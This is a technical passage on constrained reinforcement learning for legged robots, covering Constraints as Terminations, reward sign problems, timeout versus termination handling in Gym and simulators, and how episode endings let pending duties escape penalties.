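Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues later trained Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera (*SoloParkour*, 2024). The basic reward is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, so it is negative when the robot moves backward. To keep the reward from falling below zero, they add a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replace any negative total with zero.

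Suppose the command is to walk at 0.5 metres per second. A robot that walks at that speed earns 1 per step, one that stands still earns 0.5, and one that backs away at 0.3 metres per second earns 0.2. Backing away at 0.8 metres per second would earn −0.3, but the reward is raised to 0. Since rewards are never negative, the value of continuing is never negative either, and the robot can't gain just by ending the episode early.

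With clipping alone, a robot that expected zero reward on every future step would lose nothing if the episode ended, so termination would not deter it from violating the constraints. The bonus gives even an idle robot a future return of 50 at γ = 0.99. But it also makes idleness more attractive, because it raises the value of standing still from 0 to 50 and the value of walking from 50 to 100, so standing still becomes worth half as much as walking.

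The project made two further changes to CaT. First, it took the square root of each violation before scaling, so that a few extreme values don't dwarf the rest. In the torque example, the ratio of 0.25 would become 0.5, and δ would double to 0.125. Second, it adapted CaT to algorithms that learn from stored experience. The running maximum keeps changing, so a stored δ would become out of date. The software instead stores the violations and recalculates δ each time it uses them.

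On the real robot, the policies climbed a 40-centimetre step in 85 per cent of trials, leapt a gap in 70 per cent and crawled under an obstacle in every trial. Each figure comes from 20 trials, 10 for each of two training seeds. In simulation, with four seeds, Chane-Sane and colleagues looked most closely at the torque and tilt constraints. On most levels, torque violations were below 4 per cent and tilt violations below 10 per cent. They counted only runs in which the robot completed the level, to exclude extreme cases such as robots that fell off the track or got stuck at a high obstacle. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but it can't show whether robots were breaking constraints when they stopped or fell.

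A version trained without CaT in the final stage completed more of the terrain but violated the constraints much more often. The constraints therefore made the robot less able to cross obstacles, as one would expect if crossing them sometimes required exceeding its torque limit.

### Later versions of the method

Researchers have since used CaT on other robots, and some address the sign of the reward directly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which trains a two-legged robot called Bolt, defines the reward as non-negative. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) trains robots to move and handle objects, and keeps the original formula for δ.

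Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) give the fullest treatment in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity. They start from the problem that CaT weakens, at the wrong moment, the small penalties designers usually add to the reward, for instance for using power or moving jerkily. A sudden jerk raises the penalty and is also likely to break a joint limit. The factor 1 − δ then shrinks the penalty on that same step, and if the constraint is hard, the penalty disappears completely.

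Suppose that a smooth movement has a penalty of −0.1 and a jerky one −0.6. If the jerky movement breaks a soft constraint with δ = 0.25, its penalty shrinks to −0.45. If it breaks a hard constraint, its penalty becomes 0, which is better than the −0.1 for moving smoothly. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues propose replacing every such penalty with a bounded, nonnegative reward. The smooth movement might then earn 0.9 and the jerky one 0.4. A violation can only lower the 0.4, so the smooth movement still earns more for any δ.

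The robot responds to the total reward, not to its separate terms. If both movements also earned 1 for doing the task, the totals would be positive and the penalties would not cause this problem. But a robot often earns almost nothing for the task at first. In the lunar task, the target can be 2.5 metres away, and the task reward is close to zero until the robot gets near it. Penalties would then dominate the total during the approach, when the robot still has to learn where to walk. Making each term non-negative avoids this without clipping the total, which would erase the difference between a bad total and a very bad one.

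The trained policy spent up to ten times less time violating soft constraints than an unconstrained policy, and it never violated a hard one. Since the baseline had no constraints, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the penalties. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that, because P is well below 1, the best policy will generally still violate soft constraints where doing so brings enough reward. They regard a steady, low rate of violation as normal for the method.

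They also point out that, because only the largest termination probability is used, a robot that breaks several constraints at once loses no more than it would for the worst violation alone. A robot already over its torque limit can therefore exceed a speed limit by the same relative amount without losing anything more.

### What the experiments on Solo-12 found

Chane-Sane and colleagues began with a simulated robot walking on flat ground without a view of the terrain. They compared CaT with three alternatives, using four training seeds for each. The first, N-P3O, is their version of a constrained algorithm that adds a penalty to the policy update whenever a cost exceeds its limit. The second, modelled on the early-termination method of Sun and colleagues, sets δ to 1 as soon as the robot breaks any constraint. The third keeps CaT's graded violations but makes every constraint hard.

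| Method | Total reward | Time with excessive torque in any joint |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | – |

The two strict methods learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint, so if every violation ends the reward, the robot never receives any reward to learn from. This is plausible with more than 60 constraints. The last row shows that grading the violations isn't enough by itself. The low cap on δ also matters, because it leaves some reward even on the worst steps.

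The result doesn't refute Sun and colleagues' theory of early termination, which describes the best policy, not how easily an algorithm finds it. The agents in that work also had a recurrent network and far fewer constraints. The comparison with N-P3O is limited too. N-P3O had difficulty converging when the timing and number of footfalls were constraints, so the researchers turned those two into rewards, and the table reports only the torque constraint.

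They then trained policies that could sense the height of the surrounding ground and tested them on the real robot. A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position and supplied the terrain heights from a known map. In one version of CaT, the robot earned reward for following the commanded velocity. In the other, failing to follow it was a constraint violation, with an allowed speed error of 0.2 metres per second. A third set of policies kept the style constraints everywhere instead of switching them off on rough ground. Each policy type had four training seeds, and each seed made 10 attempts per obstacle, for 160 attempts in all. Each table cell gives the success rate, followed by the proportion of time with excessive torque.

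| Obstacle | Tracking as reward | Tracking as constraint | Style always enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forward | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

The robots that always had to obey the style constraints did worst on both measures. A robot can't climb onto a platform as high as its own body while staying level, so every successful climb violates a style constraint. *LoComposition* (2026), a later project on four-legged robots, avoids the conflict by using constraints only for operating limits and leaving the gait to the learning algorithm.

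### Standing still instead of ending the episode

Treating velocity tracking as a constraint instead of a reward raised the robots' average success rate from 79.4 per cent (127 of 160 attempts) to 90.6 per cent (145 of 160). Of the 18 extra successes, 17 were on the sideways stairs, where the height map shows the robot less of what is ahead.

Chane-Sane and colleagues report that the robot trained with a tracking reward often did not attempt those stairs. Standing still broke no constraint, so no termination rule could catch it. The published figures don't separate these cases from falls among the robot's 23 failures. The low rate of torque violations, 0.3 per cent, may also be partly due to them, since a robot standing in front of the stairs rarely strains its motors.

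A robot can score better by refusing a command than by following it. Suppose that it earns 1 per step for walking as commanded and 0.3 for standing still, so that standing still forever is worth 30 at γ = 0.99. Climbing the stairs takes 100 steps, after which the robot walks on without violations. If the climb also involved no violations, climbing would be worth 100. If δ averages 2 per cent during the climb, climbing is worth about 36. At 3 per cent it is worth about 26, which is less than standing still.

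The more reward a robot gets for doing nothing, the lower the δ at which refusing the command becomes the better choice. With the SoloParkour reward and a command of 0.5 metres per second, standing still is worth 50, so an average δ of 2 per cent would be enough. A survival bonus therefore gives the robot less reason to break a constraint to escape future losses, but more reason to wait for the timeout.

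Making tracking a constraint removes the advantage of waiting, because a robot that does nothing when told to walk now violates the constraint on every step. The change also more than tripled excessive torque. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the robot explores unsafe behaviour more readily to satisfy the tracking constraint. The rule of taking the largest probability could contribute, because a robot that has fallen behind its commanded speed already has a positive δ and can strain its motors up to the same relative level without losing anything more.

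### Keeping costs out of the reward

The sign problem arises because CaT enforces constraints by multiplying the reward. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) keeps constraints separate from the reward. Its reward has three terms, for following the command, saving torque and moving smoothly. Each is a negative number times a squared error, so the highest possible reward is zero. Under CaT, a robot with this reward could get that maximum by lying on its belly, because body contact is a hard constraint and would turn every penalty into zero.

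In their method, each of 11 constraints has its own predicted cost. The algorithm maximises

J + Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ) / t,

where J is the expected return, Jₖ is the expected cost for constraint k, dₖ is its limit and t sets how steeply the added term falls. The logarithm drops toward minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit, so the policy stays inside. Because the term is added to the return and never multiplies it, a violation doesn't make the robot's other penalties smaller.

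An untrained robot starts outside the limits, where the logarithm is undefined. Kim and colleagues temporarily relax the limit to just above the robot's current cost, whereas CaT caps the loss. If the limit is 2.5 and the cost is 10, the temporary limit is 10.05. It is lowered as the robot improves.

The method worked on six simulated four-legged robots and one two-legged one, and all of them met their constraints. During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real robot Raibo had costs of 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002 for joint angle, speed and torque, against limits of 0.025. In simulation, the method earned a slightly better reward (−0.242 against −0.271) and kept further inside its limits than P3O, the algorithm on which N-P3O is based. These results don't show how the method compares with CaT, because the two methods beat different versions of P3O on different tasks.

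Predicting a separate cost for each constraint requires extra computation. Kim and colleagues used one network with an output for each constraint, which took about 10 per cent of the computing time, compared with 25 per cent for separate networks. CaT's main attraction is its simplicity, since it needs no cost predictions.

Keeping costs separate does not by itself stop a robot from ending an episode early to escape negative rewards and costs. Kim and colleagues' calculation partly protects against this because it estimates each expected cost from the average cost per step, so a short episode with frequent violations still produces a high estimate. But the updates also rely on a cost critic, which would predict zero after a fall if falls counted as terminations.

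### Tasks made only of constraints

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero and define the whole task through constraints, each with a weight that the Lagrangian method adjusts during training. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic wheeled legs, and its task is to stand up. The constraints require it to reach the right pose at the final step, stay level, and avoid falling, touching the floor with its body, or swinging a leg too fast.

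Nearly everything the robot can receive under this scheme is zero or negative, and two of the failures, falling over and swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second, end the episode. The robot can therefore do better by ending the episode early. Two features of the design discourage this. First, each of these failures has its own constraint, whose weight rises if the robot keeps failing. Second, the fall constraint also applies at the final step, which for a robot that falls is the step of the fall. If the pose constraint also applies at the final step, the robot can't avoid the pose check by falling early.

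The results suggest that the robot did not use these exits. The weight on falling settled early in training, which Ishihara and colleagues attribute to the robot quickly learning not to fall. Adding the leg-swing constraint cut the joints' average top speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second over 10 runs, well below the speed that ends an episode. The real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

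They also trained the robot with five hand-written rewards, none of which got it to the upright pose. One of these gave a penalty of −1 for falling and a penalty on every step of 0.001 times the pose error. At γ = 0.99, falling would give a higher return only if the error would otherwise stay above 10, and the joints of a resting robot don't move far enough for that. This reward probably failed for some reason other than an incentive to fall.

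CaT also failed to learn the standing-up task and a simpler task in which a pendulum had to be upright only at the final step. This may be because, under the formula, a violation reduces future reward, and at the final step even δ = 1 removes only that step's reward. CaT also needs a positive reward, since multiplying zero by 1 − δ changes nothing.

The experiments don't prove this explanation, because the Lagrangian version of PPO, which doesn't use terminations, also failed on both tasks. Both methods that succeeded used a different learning algorithm, one that reuses stored experience. Ishihara and colleagues trained on the standing-up task with a single simulated robot, whereas CaT's developers used 4,096 at once. To separate the effect of termination from that of the learning algorithm, researchers could run SoloParkour's off-policy version of CaT on the algorithm that succeeded and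 check whether it still fails when the requirement applies only at the end.

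## Time limits: running out the clock and acting just before the end

Just before a time limit, an agent has little future reward to lose, and any harm it causes may not appear until the episode is over. It cannot make the limit arrive sooner, but it can save harmful actions for the last few steps, or put off actions that would lower its reward until time runs out. Whether either tactic improves its score depends on what the learning algorithm counts after the timeout.

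Pardo and colleagues distinguish time limits that are part of the task from those that exist only for training. If a technician switches the delivery robot off after 1,000 steps each evening, and its job is to do as much as it can by then, the limit is part of the task. If the owner wants the robot to work indefinitely, a designer may still stop each training episode at step 1,000 so that the robot practises from many starting points instead of spending hours in one corner of the building.

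### The learning target in each case

After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate of a state's value toward a target y. When a limit of T steps is part of the task, the target at time t is

- y = r if the episode ends on this step, for any reason;
- y = r + γV(s′, T − t − 1) otherwise.

Here r is the reward just received, and V(s′, n) is the estimated value of the next state with n steps left. The agent needs the remaining time as an input because the same state is worth much less with one step left than with 500. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness.

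When the limit exists only for training, the target is

- y = r if the task itself ends, for instance because the robot falls;
- y = r + γV(s′) otherwise, including at a timeout.

Bootstrapping means using an estimate in place of rewards the agent has not yet observed. Pardo and colleagues call bootstrapping at a timeout "partial-episode bootstrapping" because the algorithm treats the episode as part of a longer one that the software interrupted.

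An experiment with three simple learners on a small grid showed how much the target matters. Reaching a goal in one corner gave a reward of 50, and reaching a goal in the opposite corner gave 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, standing still gave 0, and episodes lasted at most 3 steps. The time-aware learner went to the nearest goal when it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed put. The learner that bootstrapped at timeouts always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the right choice if the episode could continue past the limit.

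The remaining learner did not observe the remaining time and treated timeouts as terminations. It always moved toward the nearest goal, even when it could not reach it in time. Away from the goals, two thirds of its updates included the value of the next cell and one third did not, so its estimates averaged two inconsistent targets. Pardo and colleagues' formula would give a cell four moves from the larger goal a value of about 12, although an agent starting there with 3 steps can earn nothing.

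### The Last Moment problem

The clearest example of an agent exploiting a time limit has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps.

If rewards after the limit don't count, the value of jumping depends on how many steps remain. With n steps left, including the jump itself, it is

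1 − γ − γ² − … − γⁿ⁻¹.

At γ = 0.99 this gives:

| When the agent jumps | Value of jumping |
|---|---|
| On the last step | 1 |
| With 2 steps left | 0.01 |
| With 3 steps left | −0.97 |
| With 100 steps left | −61.4 |
| At any time, if the future after the limit counts | −98 |

A time-aware agent can therefore learn to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump. It collects the reward of 1, and all the penalties would fall after the episode ends.

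The last row applies when the limit exists only for training. State B is then worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the target for jumping is 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98, even on the last step. Staying in A is worth 0, so the best policy is never to jump.

An agent that can't see the clock can't tell which step is the last. Unless the episode is only a few steps long, its best policy is to stay in A, whether or not rewards after the time limit count. Hiding the clock would prevent this exploit but would also bring back the inconsistent targets from the grid example.

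The delivery robot could face the same choice if dumping a crate in a corridor saved it 10, but the crate then got in people's way at a cost of 0.5 per step. Ignoring discounting, dumping the crate scores better when fewer than 20 steps of the episode remain afterwards. If costs after the time limit also count, with γ = 0.99, the later cost comes to 49.5 and the robot should never dump the crate.

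An agent can also score better by waiting for the time limit. Suppose the robot is blocking a doorway at a cost of 0.5 per step, and it can get out only by crossing a crowded lobby at a total cost of 20. With fewer than 40 steps left, it scores better by staying in the doorway until time runs out. If costs after the time limit are counted too, staying has a total cost of 50, so the robot should cross at once.

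### Taking risks as time runs out

In the Queue of Cars, another task from Pardo and colleagues, a car sits in slow traffic nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of moving it forward, but also a 10 per cent chance of causing a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

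When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds 80 per cent of the time and waiting only 50 per cent. Crashing is no worse than running out of time, because both score zero. With two steps left, the safer action is better, because waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for trying to overtake on both steps.

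A time-aware version of PPO learned to adjust its risk to the remaining time and the distance to the exit. Standard PPO, which couldn't observe the remaining time, learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions, and this mixture differed between random seeds.

The best-known case comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an input, using ten seeds each. In 300-step episodes, the robot that received the remaining time learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward as time expired, gaining some extra distance. Pardo and colleagues compare this to a "photo finish". The robot would generally have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

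The robot's behaviour is a good way to get as far as possible in 300 steps, because falling after the last step doesn't reduce the distance covered, but it is a bad solution if the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping. The published evidence is a picture of the robot's average final pose, which establishes the habit but not how often the robot would have fallen.

Seeing the clock also improved PPO's performance and stability across 19 simulated control tasks, especially without discounting, where the version without a clock often failed badly. On some tasks the two versions performed equally well at first, but the one without a clock later stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues explain that better agents reach the time limit more often, so they more often see similar states lead to very different returns.

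### Hopping for a million steps

Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper robot to keep going by leaving the clock out of its observations and bootstrapping at timeouts. It hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. The paper's introduction says the training episodes lasted only 200 steps, while the section on the experiment says 300. Either way, the robot hopped for more than 3,000 times as long as any training episode.

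For comparison, they trained standard PPO with limits of 300 and 1,000 steps. On both Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the bootstrapping agent did significantly better in evaluation episodes of up to a million steps. Its advantage was also large on a task with no terminal states, where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes for this task lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000.

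Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the same change with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different simulator. They averaged over ten seeds and found significant improvements, especially on HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant, both of which reached the 1,000-step limit more readily than the others. This fits the explanation, since an agent that usually falls long before the limit has few timeouts to mishandle. They published learning curves but no numerical scores.

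Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of bootstrapping at timeouts in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, resetting each copy after a fall or after 20 seconds. The critic could learn to predict falls from the robot's posture, but not timeouts, because elapsed time was not among its inputs. Bootstrapping greatly reduced the critic's error and raised the total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent on both flat and rough ground.

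These experiments show that handling timeouts correctly helps robots walk. They measured rewards but no separate safety cost, so they don't show how much cost an agent escapes when the software handles timeouts incorrectly.

### Standing still until the timeout

Some agents run out the clock by doing nothing. When Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper without discounting and without showing it the time remaining, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying upright.

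Reda and colleagues set this bonus to 0, 1 or 5 per step in Walker2d, then tested the trained policies without it. The default of 1 worked best by far. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step.

A large per-step bonus makes a robot too cautious, just as an oversized penalty for falling does. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns a bonus of 5 per step loses about 500 in discounted future bonuses if it falls. A stride that earns an extra 1 but adds half a percentage point to the risk of a fall therefore isn't worth taking, because its expected loss is 2.5. With a bonus of 1 per step, the expected loss would be only 0.5, so the stride would be worth taking.

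Bootstrapping at the timeout doesn't solve this problem. It adds the estimated value of the bonuses the robot could collect by standing there after step 1,000, so standing still looks at least as good as before.

### Two opposite mistakes

When a limit exists only for training, software can mistake a timeout for a termination, or a termination for a timeout. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 and incurs a cost of 0.1 on every step, so that at γ = 0.99 its expected future reward is 50 and its expected future cost is 10. These are the targets for its last step:

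| What happened | How the software marks it | Reward target | Cost target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time ran out | Timeout (correct) | 50 | 10 |
| Time ran out | Termination | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The robot fell | Termination (correct) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The robot fell | Timeout | 50 | 10 |

An algorithm that treats a timeout as a termination leaves out the costs and rewards that would have followed. An agent without a clock can't tell which state is the last, so the error spreads to its estimates for other states. If the robot's surroundings look the same throughout, every step seems to have a 1 in T chance of ending the episode, where T is the time limit in steps. The estimated future cost then falls from 10 to about 9.1 with a time limit of 1,000 steps, and to about 3.4 with a time limit of 50. An algorithm that compares this estimate with a cost limit of 5 would wrongly accept the policy when the time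 limit is 50 steps.

The error can also concentrate in particular places. If episodes usually time out when the robot is near the far end of a long corridor, the cost critic will learn to predict almost no further cost there, and the robot may hurry toward that end.

If the algorithm treats a fall as a timeout, it credits the robot with future reward that the robot won't receive. In the table, falling loses the robot nothing, so it has no incentive to stay upright unless the designer adds a penalty. The algorithm also counts safety costs for later unsafe steps that the robot may be unable to take.

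With negative rewards, this second mistake can remove an incentive to quit. If the expected reward is −0.5 per step, a fall marked as a termination has a target of −0.5, and one marked as a timeout has a target of −50. Bootstrapping makes the value of ending the episode equal to the estimated value of continuing, so the agent neither gains nor loses by leaving. The Farama Foundation's advice to treat leaving the permitted area as a truncation has this effect if the estimate is accurate. The estimate is probably inaccurate for a fallen robot, because no episode continues from that state.

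The reward and cost critics need to handle timeouts the same way. If only the reward critic bootstraps at a timeout, the robot's last step has a reward target of 50 and a cost target of 0.1, so whatever the robot was doing then looks almost risk-free. OmniSafe's code for algorithms such as PPO initially sets both final values to zero, then replaces both with estimates if time has run out.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a robot and can trigger an emergency stop, which ends the episode. When the software marked these stops as terminations, losing all value after the stop acted as a severe penalty. The robot learned to avoid stops even though the reward added for fine-tuning was always zero, but it also abandoned the earlier policy it was supposed to stay close to, and its success rate collapsed. The final method marks the stop as a truncation,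 so the estimated value of the next state still counts.

*ReBound* (2026) notes that in fast driving, ending the episode at a collision cuts off the value estimate there. The estimate therefore leaves out any time the car would lose afterwards getting free and picking up speed.

### What bootstrapping cannot supply

Bootstrapping estimates the rewards that would have followed the time limit, but the agent has to learn that estimate from experience. In the Last Moment problem, a new agent that has only jumped on the last step has never spent a step in state B. If its estimate for B starts at 0, the target for jumping is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, the same as if future rewards didn't count.

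This error corrects itself. If an agent without a clock prefers jumping, it will also jump early in an episode and then receive −1 on every step in B. Each of those steps lowers the estimate for B, including the last one, whose target is −1 + 0.99V(B). The estimate gradually approaches −100 even if no episode lasts anywhere near 100 steps.

Short episodes are therefore enough only when the states that follow the limit also occur before it. Suppose the delivery robot's battery lasts 1,100 steps, every episode starts with a full charge, and the limit is 1,000 steps. The robot then never experiences a flat battery. If a flat battery brings a penalty of 100, the estimate at the timeout should include about −37 for it, but the critic can only extrapolate from charge levels at which nothing bad happened.

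Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to explore. Starting some episodes with a nearly empty battery would let the robot learn about the penalty before the time limit, as long as the battery level is part of its state.

Another remedy is to observe more of the future. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) runs episodes past their nominal limit until the reward still missing is too small to matter. If no reward is larger than r_max, then after n extra steps the missing part is at most

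r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ).

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps bring this below 1. An agent that jumped at the nominal limit in the Last Moment problem would then get a return of about −97 instead of 1. The method needs an environment that can keep running past the limit, and with a 1,000-step limit it makes each full episode about 46% longer.

An estimate can also be too generous about episodes that were heading for failure. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) evaluates robot policies from recorded attempts at handling objects. Counting every timeout as a failure underrates a robot that was recovering from a mistake when time ran out. Its method instead bootstraps, giving a timed-out attempt some credit if it passed through states that led to success in other recordings. The method consistently scored best at recognising successes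 and worst at recognising failures. Its weakness at recognising failures matters more for a safety estimate, because the estimate leaves out the safety costs of the failures it misses.

### How software marks the end of an episode

For years, Gym, the most common interface between agents and environments, made it easy to confuse episodes that reached a terminal state with episodes that ran out of time. After each step, it returned a single flag, `done`, which showed only that the environment needed a reset. A separate entry, `TimeLimit.truncated`, recorded whether time had run out, but many programs ignored it. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard learning algorithm) and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

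Version 0.26 of Gym, and all versions of its successor Gymnasium, return two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. The target changes from

reward + γ × (1 − done) × next value

to

reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × next value.

The developers considered a special `done` flag that would also carry the reason an episode ended. They rejected it because old programs would have kept running without any warning while ignoring the reason.

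The Farama Foundation says that a time limit built into the task counts as a termination, and that the agent should then be able to observe the remaining time. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper always reports a truncation, even when the limit is part of the task. A designer who uses it for such a task therefore has to change the truncation to a termination and add the remaining time to the agent's observations.

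Simulators that train thousands of robots at once also distinguish timeouts from terminations. Isaac Orbit's *termination manager* stores the two separately and combines them into one signal for resets. According to *Terminations*, a page in the documentation for the robot simulator mjlab, the designer lists the conditions that end an episode and adds `time_out=True` to any that should count as truncations. One built-in condition ends the episode when the physics calculation produces invalid numbers. If the designer marks this as a failure, a robot with negative rewards could in principle gain by causing the error.

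Even when the flags are correct, the algorithm can estimate future reward and cost from the wrong state. Parallel simulators usually reset a robot as soon as its episode ends, so the next observation they return belongs to the new episode. If the algorithm uses that observation, a robot that was falling into a crowd when time ran out would be assigned the estimated reward and cost of one standing safely at its starting point.

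In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) changed their software to store the observation from just before the reset, rather than its estimated value. Their algorithm reuses old experience, so a stored estimate would go out of date. With this and several other changes, the algorithm matched or exceeded PPO's rewards on seven types of legged robot. They did not test the timeout correction separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

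A robot can also fall on the very step when time runs out. The fall should take priority, since there is no future to estimate. But the formula that Sabatini and colleagues use multiplies the next value by

b + 1 − d,

where b is 1 at a timeout and d is 1 at any ending. If both are 1, the result is 1, and the algorithm bootstraps from the fallen robot. A published copy of OmniSafe's code for algorithms that reuse experience has the same flaw, because it records a termination only when the truncation flag is off. The error affects at most one step per episode, and an agent without a clock can't aim for it.

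Developers were still finding mistakes of this kind in 2026. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, separates terminations and truncations from a third boundary, where a batch of training data ends but the episode continues. In January 2026, MatthewCWeston (2026), a contributor to the RLlib library, reported two errors that occurred when the software relied entirely on one-step bootstrapping. The software left out the estimated value of the last observation in truncated episodes. It also placed the termination flag one step too early, so rewards given at the end of an episode never reached the targets for earlier states. A penalty for falling could then affect only a robot's final action, when it might be too late to stay upright.

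## How a pending duty disappears when the episode ends

The delivery robot's pending duty to shut the fire door doesn't affect its score until the deadline passes, and the episode may end before then. The robot's sensors may not show the duty either.

### Making a duty visible to the learner

At step 60, the robot might be in a corridor with an open fire door behind it. If it opened the door at step 20 and must shut it within 50 steps, it has 10 steps left. If a caretaker propped the door open that morning, the robot has no duty at all. The robot's sensors give the same readings in both cases, so a policy based only on the physical state has to act the same way in both. During training, the same state leads to a penalty on some occasions and not on others, and the learning algorithm learns an average of the two.

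The designer can solve this by adding a record of the duty to the agent's state. A simple tracker can follow the trigger, the discharging condition and the time limit from Oldenburg and Tan's definition. For the fire door it has four states:

| Tracker state | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The robot has not opened the door | Opening the door makes the duty pending |
| Pending | The door is open and time remains | Shutting the door discharges the duty; running out of time violates it |
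| Discharged | The robot shut the door in time | Opening the door again starts a new duty |
| Violated | Time ran out with the door open | The designer decides |

A tracker that also gives rewards is called a reward machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite-state machine that reads which facts are true at each step, such as "door open" or "robot docked", then changes state and gives a reward based on that change. A penalty at step 70 for a door opened at step 20 depends on the past, but standard learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state. Adding the tracker's state to the physical state meets that requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes this as keeping enough memory for standard algorithms to work.

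The tracker also has to record how much time is left. It could have 50 pending states, one for each number of steps remaining, for a total of 53 states. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) instead adds clocks to the reward machine, so that its rules can depend on elapsed time. In the paper's example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger before a clock passes 14. When the clocks count in whole steps, the algorithm still adds their readings to the agent's state, but it can stop counting at the largest number in any rule, because all later readings have the same effect.

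A tracker lets the agent detect its duty but doesn't give it an incentive to fulfil it. Oldenburg and Tan's agents plan ahead using a model of their environment. When a duty is triggered, the agent stops planning for its usual rewards and plans to fulfil the duty, which earns it a reward of 1. It handles multiple duties in the order in which they arose, so a duty with a limit of 20 steps could expire while the agent works on an earlier one with a limit of 100. An agent that learns by maximising its total reward doesn't switch goals in this way, and it will fulfil a duty only if doing so earns more total reward than the alternatives.

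### The gap before the deadline

The robot opens the door at step 20 and has 50 steps to shut it, so the deadline is step 70. Going back to shut it costs 5, and a violation costs 10. Without discounting, and counting only these two costs, the robot's options are:

- shut the door in time, for a score of −5;
- ignore the door and keep working past step 70, for a score of −10;
- dock at step 60 with the door open, for a score of 0.

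Docking scores best because it avoids the penalty, which applies when the tracker changes from pending to violated. At step 60 the duty is still pending, and the episode ends before that change can happen. This is another case of the general stopping condition, with K = 0 and V(s) ≤ −5.

Increasing the penalty for a violation to 1,000 doesn't help, because docking still scores 0. If the robot might fail to shut the door in time, the larger penalty can even make docking more attractive, as with an oversized penalty for falling.

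The value of the remaining work can outweigh this incentive. A robot that docks at step 60 gives up its remaining deliveries, so if they are worth more than 5, it does better to shut the door and carry on. The loophole therefore matters most near the end of a round. It also matters near the time limit, even if the robot can't dock. Any door the robot opens after step 950 has a deadline later than step 1,000, so if the objective excludes everything after the timeout, the robot can leave all those doors open without penalty.

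Discounting gives the robot a reason to delay. At γ = 0.99, shutting the door at step 20 lowers the robot's return from that step by 5, while shutting it 49 steps later lowers that return by only about 3.1. If the robot gets a chance to end the episode in the meantime, it avoids the loss altogether.

If the duty has no deadline, the tracker can never change from pending to violated, because however long the episode lasts, the robot could still shut the door on the next step.

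### Strict and lenient readings

A requirement such as "the robot will shut the door" can still be undecided when an episode ends. On a strict reading, the robot has failed because it did not shut the door during the episode, but on a lenient reading it has complied because nothing in the episode contradicts the requirement. The lenient reading therefore lets the robot escape the duty by ending the episode before it shuts the door.

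The reading can depend on how the designer writes the requirement. Researchers often use a temporal logic called LTLf, which describes finite sequences of events. "The robot eventually shuts the door" is strict in LTLf, because the robot has to shut it before the sequence ends. But Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, write a duty with a deadline as

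□(β → α R ¬δ),

where β is the trigger, α is the discharge and δ is the arrival of the deadline. The formula requires that, after every trigger, the deadline does not arrive before the agent has discharged the duty. An episode that ends at step 60 satisfies it, because the deadline never arrives.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, describe the violation instead:

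◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)).

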